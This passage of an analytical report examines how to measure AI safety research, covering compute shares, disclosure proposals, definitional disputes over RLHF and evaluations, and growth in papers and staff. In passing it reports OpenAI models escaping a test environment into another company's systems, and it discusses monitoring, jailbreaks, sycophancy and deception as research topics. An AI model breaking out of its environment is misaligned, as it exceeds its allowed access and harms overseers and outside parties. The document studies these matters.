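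The 6% is a share of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development that week, not of all the compute it used. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the figure excludes work that improves both capabilities and safety. It also excludes a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for both reasons.

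The rule for mixed work could affect the figure more than anything else. Applied strictly, it would exclude RLHF, for example. If mixed work took 10% of Anthropic's research compute (an invented number), counting all of it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 16%. Readers who consider RLHF alignment research and readers who consider it product development would then have estimates for the same week that differ by a factor of almost three.

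Sorting errors can distort a small share of compute, just as they can distort counts of a rare kind of paper. The distortion depends on the amount of compute in the wrong category, not the number of jobs. A company could sort 99% of its jobs correctly and still get the safety share badly wrong if the remaining 1% included a large training run.

IT之家 and EconoTimes agree on the 6% but disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which would mean that safety researchers rely on AI agents about twice as heavily as the company's researchers do on average. EconoTimes reports it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, whether or not that research is about safety.

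Data from a single week can show roughly how Anthropic divided its research compute, but not whether safety's share was rising or falling, and the week may not have been typical. For example, if a laboratory's safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week and everyone else uses 94, safety's share is 6%. If a large training run ends and 40 of those 94 units stand idle until the next one, safety's share of the compute in use rises to 10%, even though the safety researchers are using the same amount.

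Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. A safety share measured during those two weeks would probably have been unusually high. Anthropic chose which week to measure and published the result two months later. Nothing suggests that it picked a flattering week, but measuring a series of weeks fixed in advance would remove the doubt.

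The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company cautions against reading it as a measure of its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes, and IT之家 says the lack of common methods and independent checks makes it hard to compare companies. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

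The 6% is also hard to compare with the staff estimates. Olson's 3.4% was safety's share of all employees at four companies, including salespeople, while the 6% leaves out the compute that serves customers. The higher compute share therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's safety researchers get more chips per person than their colleagues.

### Figures from other companies

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published a safety share of its research compute. The closest figure from OpenAI is the one in the title of Constantin's article. After its models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. OpenAI said the system increased the compute needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

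This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. It is the compute that monitoring adds relative to the research compute it covers, so it isn't a safety share. If the system covered half of OpenAI's research compute, monitoring would add 10 units to every 100 and take up about 9% of the new total. If it covered a tenth, monitoring would take up about 2%. Constantin doesn't give the coverage. Monitoring is also an ongoing part of doing risky research safely, and a company could continue it indefinitely without learning anything new about alignment. It might well be classified as safety, but it would be odd to count it as growth in the alignment research field.

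For Google DeepMind and Meta, even the denominator of the safety share is hard to determine. Epoch AI points out that both laboratories belong to parent companies that use only part of their enormous computing fleets for frontier AI. Safety research's share of Google's total compute would be tiny, and would mostly reflect the size of Google's other businesses.

### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

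*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a standard way for companies to report these numbers. The paper argues for slowing AI development by limiting how much compute companies use to make models more capable, and nobody can enforce such a limit without knowing where the compute goes. The scheme has four steps.

The company first logs everything it runs. Each entry includes the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, who started the job and what kind of work it was. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets and links to any further jobs and agents they launched, which makes it hard to disguise a large experiment as a small one. For jobs in which a model answers requests, the log includes the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of the output was later used in training, along with transcripts unless the company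 has agreed not to keep them.

The company next converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Work that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to err towards counting doubtful work as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.

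It then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of some non-capabilities projects. Dean and Larsen suggest describing about 30, drawn at random in proportion to the compute each project used. If a reader finds none of the 30 mislabelled, they can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about a tenth of the compute reported as non-capabilities work was really something else. This check works only if the descriptions are honest, and it can't detect safety work that the company wrongly filed under capabilities.

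Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 law requires of large developers, and move to financial filings or dedicated regulation later. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat. Their main worries include companies using computers outside their own records and labelling capabilities work as something else. They think extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6%.

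An error of that size might be tolerable for enforcing a limit on capabilities research, which takes up most of the compute in the example. But it could make the estimate useless for measuring safety research. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, the error is larger than the 4% used for all non-capabilities research.

The next table shows their example of what a company might report today, alongside what it might report after shifting compute away from capabilities research. The second column comes from the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, where Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

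| Use of compute | Example today | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use fed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The blog describes the 2% as part of the 19%, but the first column adds up to 100% only if the two figures are separate. The 1% in the second column is what remains after subtracting the other uses.

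The safety share in the first column depends on what is counted. Non-capabilities research is 4/68, or 5.9%, of all research. Adding safeguard classifiers to both the numerator and the denominator raises the share to 8/72, or 11.1%. As a share of all compute, including idle chips, non-capabilities research is 4%. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures, so two companies that divide their compute identically could report 11% and 4%.

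The 5.9% is very close to Anthropic's 6% but isn't independent support for it, because it comes from an illustrative example that may well have been built with Anthropic's disclosure in mind. Non-capabilities research is also a leftover category, so it could include narrow product work that has little to do with either safety or capabilities.

A share doesn't show where extra safety compute came from. Suppose the company in the first column doubles non-capabilities research from 4% to 8% of its compute. If the extra compute comes from serving customers, non-capabilities research rises to 8/72, or 11.1%, of research compute. If it comes from capabilities research, the share rises to 8/68, or 11.8%. The two shares are nearly the same, but capabilities research shrinks only in the second case, by about 6%.

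Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the model, taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also delays better models for customers. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and falls to 51% when customers give up compute early on. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, such as how much a given amount of compute improves safety. Still, they are a reason not to treat a low safety share of research compute as proof that a company must cut capabilities research to do more on safety.

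Governments could also collect figures on the distribution of compute confidentially, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Chan and colleagues recommended this several months before Dean and Larsen wrote. Totals would hide which companies were neglecting safety, but they would work just as well as separate figures for each company for measuring the size of the field, and companies might object to them less.

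### Growth in safety compute

Total compute is growing so fast that a company's safety compute can grow quickly even as its share of the total falls. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarterly figure is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, so the annual rate of spending rose about 90-fold in a little over three years. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

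Anthropic's filing for its share sale provides a check on the recent figure. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs were 58% of revenue, which works out to about $9.9 billion. This agrees with the recent figure, which shows that the numbers refer to the same thing, but they may all come from the same accounts.

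If a company's compute quadruples in a year while safety's share falls from 10% to 6%, its safety compute still grows 2.4-fold:

$$4 \times \frac{6\%}{10\%} = 2.4$$

Safety's share would have to fall below 2.5% before the amount of safety compute began to shrink.

Nobody has published Anthropic's safety share for 2023, so the actual growth in its safety compute since then is unknown. But its total spending has grown so much that it very likely spends several times as much on safety compute as it did in 2023, whatever has happened to the share. Suppose safety took half of Anthropic's research compute in 2023, which is surely too high, and 6% in the third quarter of 2026. Spending on safety compute would still have risen about 11-fold if research took the same proportion of all compute in both years, and five- to sixfold if that proportion had halved as Anthropic gained customers.

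The 6% applies only to research compute, so converting it to dollars also requires an assumption about research's share of compute spending. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's operating expenses separates research compute from other compute, but the total above includes both. If half of the third-quarter spending went to research and the July week was typical, safety compute cost about $300 million in three months, more than two-thirds of what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. If only a quarter of the spending went to research, the figure would be $150 million.

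More spending on safety compute may not lead to more safety experiments. Some experiments require the newest models, which tend to cost more to train and test as they grow. If the cost of such an experiment quadrupled along with the company's compute, 2.4 times the safety compute would pay for 40% fewer of them. Researchers who can work with small models wouldn't face that increase. They could run 2.4 times as many experiments, or more if computing power got cheaper, as it tends to.

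## Which work counts as alignment research

Most disagreements about what to count concern product safety, evaluations and preference tuning (RLHF and similar methods). Including or excluding this work can greatly change the measured size of the field. Arb Research, the group behind the 2025 shallow review, estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, the tuning that most AI companies do after a model's initial training. McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs in the whole field. If that count includes none of the 500, adding them would raise the total by more than 80%.

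### Four possible tests

Someone deciding whether a project is alignment research could ask what the researcher was trying to achieve, what the project is about, whether a company would have done it anyway to make money, or whether it advances safety more than capabilities.

Arb Research's definition relies on the researcher's aim. It covers technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects", and excludes misuse, products and tests of general capabilities. This separates people who worry about losing control of AI from people who want a better chatbot. But aims are hard to observe, and anyone can claim to have them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, point out that researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants, and that papers from famous safety researchers often count as safety by default.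 Arb Research also doesn't apply its definition strictly. It lists iterative alignment as a safety agenda, although many people doing it presumably just want to improve a product.

Large-scale counts classify papers by subject matter, which can put very different projects in the same category. A paper on training models to write advertisements that people prefer could count as alignment research because it uses the same methods as a paper on training models to be honest.

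The commercial test counts research that exists only because people worry about AI risk. Nobody can observe what research companies would have done without that worry, and it would change with the market. If customers start paying more for AI agents that follow instructions reliably, research on that problem drops out of the count just as companies do more of it. The test is therefore a poor way to measure whether competition has increased alignment research, because it excludes the work that competition is most likely to increase.

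Ren and colleagues favour the last test. They define differential safety progress as technical progress that improves a system's safety disproportionately compared with its other properties. This test is probably closest to what safety funders want, but safety and capabilities have no common unit. If a training method halves how often a model deceives its users and also makes it 10% better at programming, people can reasonably disagree about which gain is larger.

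A stricter version excludes any work that improves capabilities at all. This would exclude AE Studio's search for methods that make a model both better aligned and more capable ("negative alignment taxes"), which is one of the agendas in Arb Research's review. The search is clearly alignment research if judged by its aim.

The next table applies the four tests to the three disputed kinds of work.

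| Test | Product safety | Evaluations | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's aim | Mostly excluded, since the aim is a safe product now | Included if the worry is about future systems | Early RLHF research included, routine tuning mostly excluded |
| Subject matter | Included only if it concerns the model's own behaviour | Tests of tendencies included, tests of abilities excluded | Included |
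| Not done anyway for profit | Mostly excluded | Tests for deception mostly included, tests of usefulness excluded | Excluded today, disputed for early research |
| Advances safety more than capabilities | Mostly included | Mostly included, if anyone acts on the results | Disputed |

Each of the three counts as alignment research under some tests but not others. Preference tuning is the hardest to classify, and the debate about it is the best documented.

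### The dispute over RLHF

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve people judging what an AI system does, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and training it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into serious trouble, since consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do a lot of damage. But he also thought that much earlier alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF already solves, rather than the important ways it fails. On this view, researchers needed the basic method to find out what was still missing.

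Christiano also argued that the work on RLHF did little to speed up AI, because companies could get nearly the same commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers. He thought RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that other people would almost certainly have developed it by then. More generally, he expected safety researchers to account for little of the progress in capabilities, because they are few and aren't trying to accelerate it.

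His critics' best evidence was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. One critic argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that no other capabilities-focused lab, except perhaps Anthropic, had built its own RLHF system. The critic also thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

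Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue. The disagreement narrowed once the critic explained that the $10 billion was part of the $200 billion to $500 billion invested in AI that year. Christiano accepted an increase of 2% to 5%, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, and saw a small chance of a far larger effect on competition. The critic raised the figure for ChatGPT's impact by half after an estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly users.

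A paper count could gain or lose many papers depending on how broadly the classifier defines "RLHF". OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained the newer text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, using a second model that predicts human ratings. Some people use "RLHF" broadly enough to cover both, since both relied on human ratings. This ambiguity also makes it harder to tell from the two models how much RLHF added. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, but commenters noted that the newer model could also have had different data or other changes.

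The critics also argued, without relying on the numbers, that Christiano's work achieved nothing for alignment if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right that this isn't a strict dilemma, but the objection limits his defence, because the more certain it is that others would soon have developed RLHF, the smaller both the harm and the benefit of doing it first.

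One commenter was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". The commenter said that John Schulman, whose team was thought to have built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done it or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercialisation.

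A count of alignment research needs a rule that separates Christiano's research from the tuning that hundreds of company staff do today. It doesn't need to settle what would have happened without the early research, which neither side established. Christiano offers a rule when he says that work on RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that alignment research should address real alignment problems. Under this rule, the count would include a study of how to train a model whose answers people can't check, but exclude tuning the next version of a chatbot to be more popular. The rule is stricter than a search by topic, and it prevents a method's commercial success from looking like growth in alignment research. Someone would have to read the papers to apply it, since an abstract about "preference optimisation" may not make clear which kind of study it describes.

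### Whether safety benchmarks track general capability

Ren and colleagues tried to replace arguments like these with measurements. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension, into one capabilities score per model. This score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case about 71%. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capabilities ranking (the Spearman correlation).

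The next table gives some of the results. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model, so a positive correlation means that more capable models tend to look safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
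| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user favours | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely measure general capability. Safetywashing is when a company raises its score on these benchmarks by training a bigger model, then presents the result as progress on safety. The paper used Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench as its alignment benchmarks, so the finding is directly relevant to preference tuning.

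The evidence is stronger for MT-Bench than for Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's 62% is its correlation with the combined score. Comparing it with the 67.5% average correlation between ability tests, which Ren and colleagues note, makes Chatbot Arena look more typical of an ability test than it is, because individual tests agree more closely with a combined score than with one another. If the score captures 70.8% of the variation, the typical ability test's correlation with it is about √0.708, or 84%. This holds for ordinary correlations, and rank correlations should usually be similar. MT-Bench's correlation is close to 84%, while Chatbot Arena's is well below it.

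A correlation across models also can't show what a particular piece of research achieved. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on one test, so it is nearly useless for comparing the calibration of different models. But it can show whether a new technique improves the calibration of a single model. To find out whether a form of preference tuning advances safety more than capabilities, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and measure the change in each. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could agree to hold the model constant, but expect a popular benchmark to create strong pressure to break the agreement.

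The results don't support Ren and colleagues' broader claim that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research, which they base on how often its verbal arguments fail to predict the correlations. As they acknowledge, the benchmarks don't capture the failures that worry alignment theorists if those appear only in unusual situations or in much stronger models. They also left out research on models' internal workings, the largest topic in the Tracker's count, because they found no well-established benchmarks for it. The correlations describe models available in 2024, such as Llama-3 70B, and may not hold for current ones.

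Roytburg and Miller later applied the criticism more widely, citing it against the use of benchmarks and red-teaming as stand-ins for moral criteria. Its main lesson for counting the field is that a paper doesn't count as safety research just because it reports a better score on something called a safety benchmark.

### Evaluations

A test for dangerous behaviour doesn't make a model safer by itself. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely, from risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. Evaluations mostly belong to the second category. Carlsmith treats both abilities as necessary, along with the ability to hold back development when it isn't safe.

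How much a test reduces risk depends on what people do with the result. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, a test catches 80% of those, and the developer fixes half of the models caught. The share of models released with the tendency falls from 10% to 6%. If the developer ignores every result, the share stays at 10%.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) questions that last step. Under the policy Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that pressure to continue would be strong. He expects the policy to lead to a kind of safetywashing, in which companies carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

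Evaluations can also help capabilities a little. A comment quoted in *Request stop advancing AI capabilities* suggests that tests by ARC Evals, now called METR, may have inspired the people who built AutoGPT, an early AI agent. The commenter thought this made a difference of a few weeks at most, since others were already building similar tools, and that the benefits of the tests were much larger.

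Tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives its overseers, have a strong claim to be alignment research even if no company acts on them, because researchers need them to find out whether an alignment method works. Tests of dangerous abilities belong in a count of safety research but not in a narrow count of alignment research, since a model that can design a pathogen may still be aligned with its developer. Leaving these tests out would reduce staff counts more than paper counts. METR alone has 5% of the technical FTEs on McAleese's list, while papers on dangerous-capability evaluations are about 2% of the Tracker's total.

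### Product safety

Research on a current product can matter for stronger models if the same problem will remain and the same method will still work. Ren and colleagues offer a way to check the first condition. They advise safety researchers to set aside problems that disappear as models grow and concentrate on those that persist or get worse. In their data, more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks and considerably more sycophantic, so neither problem was limited to one generation of chatbots.

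Some older robustness research failed this check. The ANLI benchmark consists of language questions that researchers chose because they fooled the best models of the time. By 2024, scores on it had an 82% correlation with general capability, though Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured something distinct from general capability. A fixed list of topics would keep counting such work as safety research after ordinary progress had largely solved the problem.

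A method can become obsolete even if the problem it addresses persists. A list of banned phrases and a program that monitors a model's reasoning can both block jailbreaks. The list is useless against a new wording, but the monitor might work on a stronger model if that model's reasoning stays readable and honest. Arb Research includes monitors, classifiers and similar defences in its review because they could prevent harm even if the underlying model isn't safe. That is a good reason to count research on how well such defences work against capable opponents, but it doesn't apply to most of a trust-and-safety team's daily work, such as reviewing banned accounts or adapting a filter to one country's laws.

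It is hard for people outside a company to separate its research from its product work. For example, an engineer may build a misuse classifier, publish a paper on why it resists attack, and spend the rest of the year adjusting it for customers. A paper count includes the publication, and a staff count may include the engineer's whole year. Only a record of how the engineer spent the time could separate the two kinds of work.

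### Definitions for description and for regulation

ETO's broad definition, designed to describe a body of literature, covers explainability, bias, robustness to unfamiliar data, and even user training if that affects how well a deployed system works. To keep the category from covering all of AI, ETO requires that safety be an article's main subject. A paper on making AI systems more accurate in general doesn't qualify, even though accuracy helps robustness. An argument that utilitarian ethics are correct probably doesn't qualify either, but a method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values probably does.

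Some of ETO's exclusions particularly affect alignment research. ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas, and is less likely to include papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work. Roytburg and Miller describe the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the one that turned philosophical worries about AI into a technical research agenda. ETO's rules would probably exclude that paper from AI safety research but include a study of how well a car's cameras work in fog.

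Including research on bias and fairness also makes the count much larger. In Roytburg and Miller's data, adding the 2,959 papers purely about ethics to the 3,483 at least partly about safety would raise the total by 85%. They argue that the two fields should work together more closely, but their results are a reason to count them separately for now. Among authors with at least two papers in the data, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

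Westover and Sheffield wrote their definition for a different purpose, to support limits on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The definition has to meet three conditions. Restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, companies must not be able to escape it by relabelling or adjusting their work, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three, but they prefer a narrower rule, partly because it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety.

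Such a rule should count doubtful work as capabilities work because the two possible mistakes have unequal costs. Let *p* be the probability that a project really is capabilities research, *M* the cost of missing it if it is, and *W* the cost of wrongly restricting it if it isn't. Restricting the project has the lower expected cost if

$$p > \frac{W}{M + W}$$

If failing to restrict a capabilities project is nine times as bad as needlessly restricting another project, a regulator should restrict any project with more than a 10% chance of being capabilities research. If 100 doubtful projects each have a 20% chance, the regulator should restrict all of them, but someone describing the field should estimate that about 20 are capabilities research and 80 are not. Using the regulator's list to describe the field would leave those 80 out of the safety total.

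Dean and Larsen make a similar choice in their disclosure scheme. They write that the exact definition isn't very important as long as companies can't use supposedly harmless compute to greatly improve capabilities. The definition matters a great deal for measuring safety research, because a share that leaves out all mixed work, like Anthropic's 6%, is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

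Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. A theorist who works with pen and paper hardly matters for a limit on compute, but counts as one FTE in a measure of the number of researchers. A regulator may also need to revise the rule whenever companies find a way around it, while anyone measuring growth needs to use the same definition every year or have a way to apply the new one to old data.

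### Recounting the Tracker's papers

In the Tracker's data, these choices can change the count by hundreds of papers. Its language model assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 topics. The largest are interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164), which studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't fully judge.

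Readers who think companies would do most training, robustness and misuse work anyway could exclude alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards. Readers interested only in problems closely tied to very capable systems could keep just seven topics: scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, scheming and deception, agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason), control, and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them).

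| Topics counted | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 2,328 | 100% | 4.2% |
| All except the four dropped above | 1,088 | 47% | 2.0% |
| The seven topics plus interpretability | 1,004 | 43% | 1.8% |
| The seven topics plus alignment training | 804 | 35% | 1.4% |
| The seven topics | 347 | 15% | 0.6% |

The broadest total is almost seven times the narrowest. Most of the difference comes from a few large topics, so including or excluding a small one, such as the nine papers on control, barely changes the total. Interpretability alone accounts for most of the gap between 1,088 and 347. Whether it counts as alignment research is unclear, because studying a model's internals might help detect deception, improve performance or just satisfy curiosity.

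None of these totals is a reliable count of alignment research. The seven topics leave out alignment training, which fits the ordinary meaning of alignment better than anything else on the list, and include tests of dangerous abilities, which don't fit it well. Sorting by topic also puts Christiano's kind of RLHF research in the same group as routine tuning. The Tracker scored every safety paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to the paper. Combining that score with the topics might work better than topics alone.

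The totals by topic combine all years, so they can't show how fast the field grew under each definition. About three-quarters of the papers are from 2025 and 2026, so the totals reveal little about the early years. But the Tracker's creators have released their data and classifications, so anyone can count the papers in their chosen topics for each year.

Growth would probably be faster under the narrow definition. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, so excluding it would remove a good part of the early total, while dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and monitoring started from almost nothing. But the growth rate would be very unreliable, because the Tracker found only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022. If the seven topics made up 15% of those, as they do over the whole period, that would be about 17 papers in four years. Starting in 2024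 would give a firmer base of perhaps 55 papers, but only three years of data, the last of which is incomplete.

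## Why the measures give different growth rates

The growth rates reported so far cover different years and come in different forms, from fitted curves to total increases over a period. The table below converts the main ones to annual rates. Apart from the fitted curve, each rate uses only the first and last figures of its series. All cover AI safety research as a whole, not just alignment.

| Series | Years | Calculation | Annual growth |
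|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, McAleese's fitted curve | 2010–2025 | curve through 16 yearly totals | 21% |
| Technical FTEs, McAleese's two counts | 2022–2025 | (620/300)^(1/3) − 1 | 27% |
| ETO safety articles, worldwide | 2017–2022 | 4.15^(1/5) − 1 | 33% |
| ETO safety articles, United States | 2019–2024 | 1.66^(1/5) − 1 | 11% |
| Tracker, safety papers | 2019–2026 | (999/9)^(1/7) − 1 | 96% |
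| Tracker, share of accepted papers | 2019–2026 | (8.3/0.3)^(1/7) − 1 | 61% |
| *Whose Safety?*, safety papers | 2020–2025 | (1,282/34)^(1/5) − 1 | 107% |
| *Whose Safety?*, share of accepted papers | 2020–2025 | (6.4/0.5)^(1/5) − 1 | 67% |

Output takes almost seven years to double at the slowest of these rates and less than one year at the fastest. The slowest rate covers only the United States. In the same release of ETO's data, China's output grew 36% a year and India's 74%, so the American rate is a poor estimate of growth across the whole field.

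### Different years and definitions

The gap between staff growth and paper growth widens when the measures cover similar years. McAleese's total for technical staff grew about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The Tracker's count of safety papers rose from an average of about 40 a year in 2021 and 2022 to 744 in 2025, or about 130% a year. Silva and Oduro's figures for *Whose Safety?* give a similar rate.

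Timing explains part of the gap between ETO's 33% growth rate and the rates from the conference counts, because ETO's series ends in 2022, before the sharpest rise in safety papers. Between 2020 and 2023, the Tracker's count grew 57% a year and Silva and Oduro's grew 68%, both well below their rates for the whole period.

The breadth of the definition probably matters more. Silva and Oduro's safety share grew about 32% a year when they included papers in which safety was a minor topic, and 67% a year when they excluded them. Safety and ethics together grew 19% a year as a share of accepted papers. ETO's definition covers almost any work on making AI systems function reliably, and its safety share grew about 13% a year. Research on the safety of frontier models could multiply 30-fold in a few years because it barely existed in 2019. Broad definitions start with large, established literatures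 on subjects such as robustness and explainability, which can't grow that fast.

### Possible explanations for the rapid growth in papers

The Tracker's series starts with only nine papers in 2019, which makes its growth rate uncertain. If the true number were 30, growth would be 65% a year instead of 96%. But the small starting number can't be the main reason for the rapid growth, because the count grew even faster after it reached 101 in 2023. It rose 115% a year from then to 2026, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS.

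In both conference counts, the total number of accepted papers grew by a little over 20% a year. This accounts for about 30% of the increase in safety papers on a logarithmic scale, where the growth of the conferences and the growth of safety's share add up to the total. In ETO's data for 2017–2022, the growth of AI research accounts for more than half of the increase. McAleese's staff totals grew about as fast as the conferences, so on these figures safety organisations grew at roughly the same rate as machine learning, while safety papers grew much faster.

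Higher output per person could explain some of the gap between growth in papers and growth in staff, but probably not all of it. Dividing the Tracker's papers by McAleese's staff totals gives about 0.13 papers per FTE in 2022 and 1.2 in 2025, and a ninefold rise in three years is hard to believe. The number of papers with a link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, or 63% a year, which is also faster than staff numbers grew. Some of that could be higher productivity, but it could also come from researchers submitting work to conferences that they would once have posted on a forum.

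The headcounts miss many academics, but this affects their growth rate only if the missing group grew at a different pace. If McAleese's list covered half the field in both years, the field grew as fast as the list. But if the 2022 count of 300 missed 600 people and the 2025 count of 620 missed 2,400 (invented numbers for the people missed), the field grew 50% a year, not 27%. Nobody has counted the missing group twice, so its growth is unknown.

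The paper data suggests that research from outside safety organisations grew quickly. About a third of the Tracker's safety papers from before 2026 had a link to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 16% of the 2026 papers whose full text was available (150 of 954). This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, and it suggests that people outside safety organisations write a growing majority of the papers. Many of them may contribute only briefly, since just 13% of the safety authors in Roytburg and Miller's data had more than one paper.

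These authors may be new to safety research, or they may be doing much the same research under a new name. Paper counts can't distinguish the two. Relabelling is very unlikely to explain the whole increase, though. If half of Silva and Oduro's 1,282 papers from 2025 were relabelled work, the number of remaining papers would still have grown 80% a year since 2020. To bring growth down to 27%, about 91% of the 2025 papers would have to be relabelled work. Anyone with the Tracker's data could test this more directly by looking up what the people who wrote recent safety papers were publishing five years earlier.

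### Automated alignment research

AI tools can also raise output without adding people, but they came too late to explain much of the growth in the table. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. Researchers did most of the work behind the 2025 and 2026 conference papers before that increase, though they may have had lighter AI help with code and writing.

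Anthropic's estimate uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Led" seems to mean AL4, at which AI can complete most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude-based evaluator rated the level of automation. No category reached full autonomy. If the evaluator overrates automation, the 26% is too high, but a constant bias would be unlikely to produce such a steep rise in six months.

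The 26% figure covers all AI research and development at one company, so it doesn't measure how much alignment research AI leads. The clearest evidence on that comes from an August 2026 experiment described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the result so the others could build on it.

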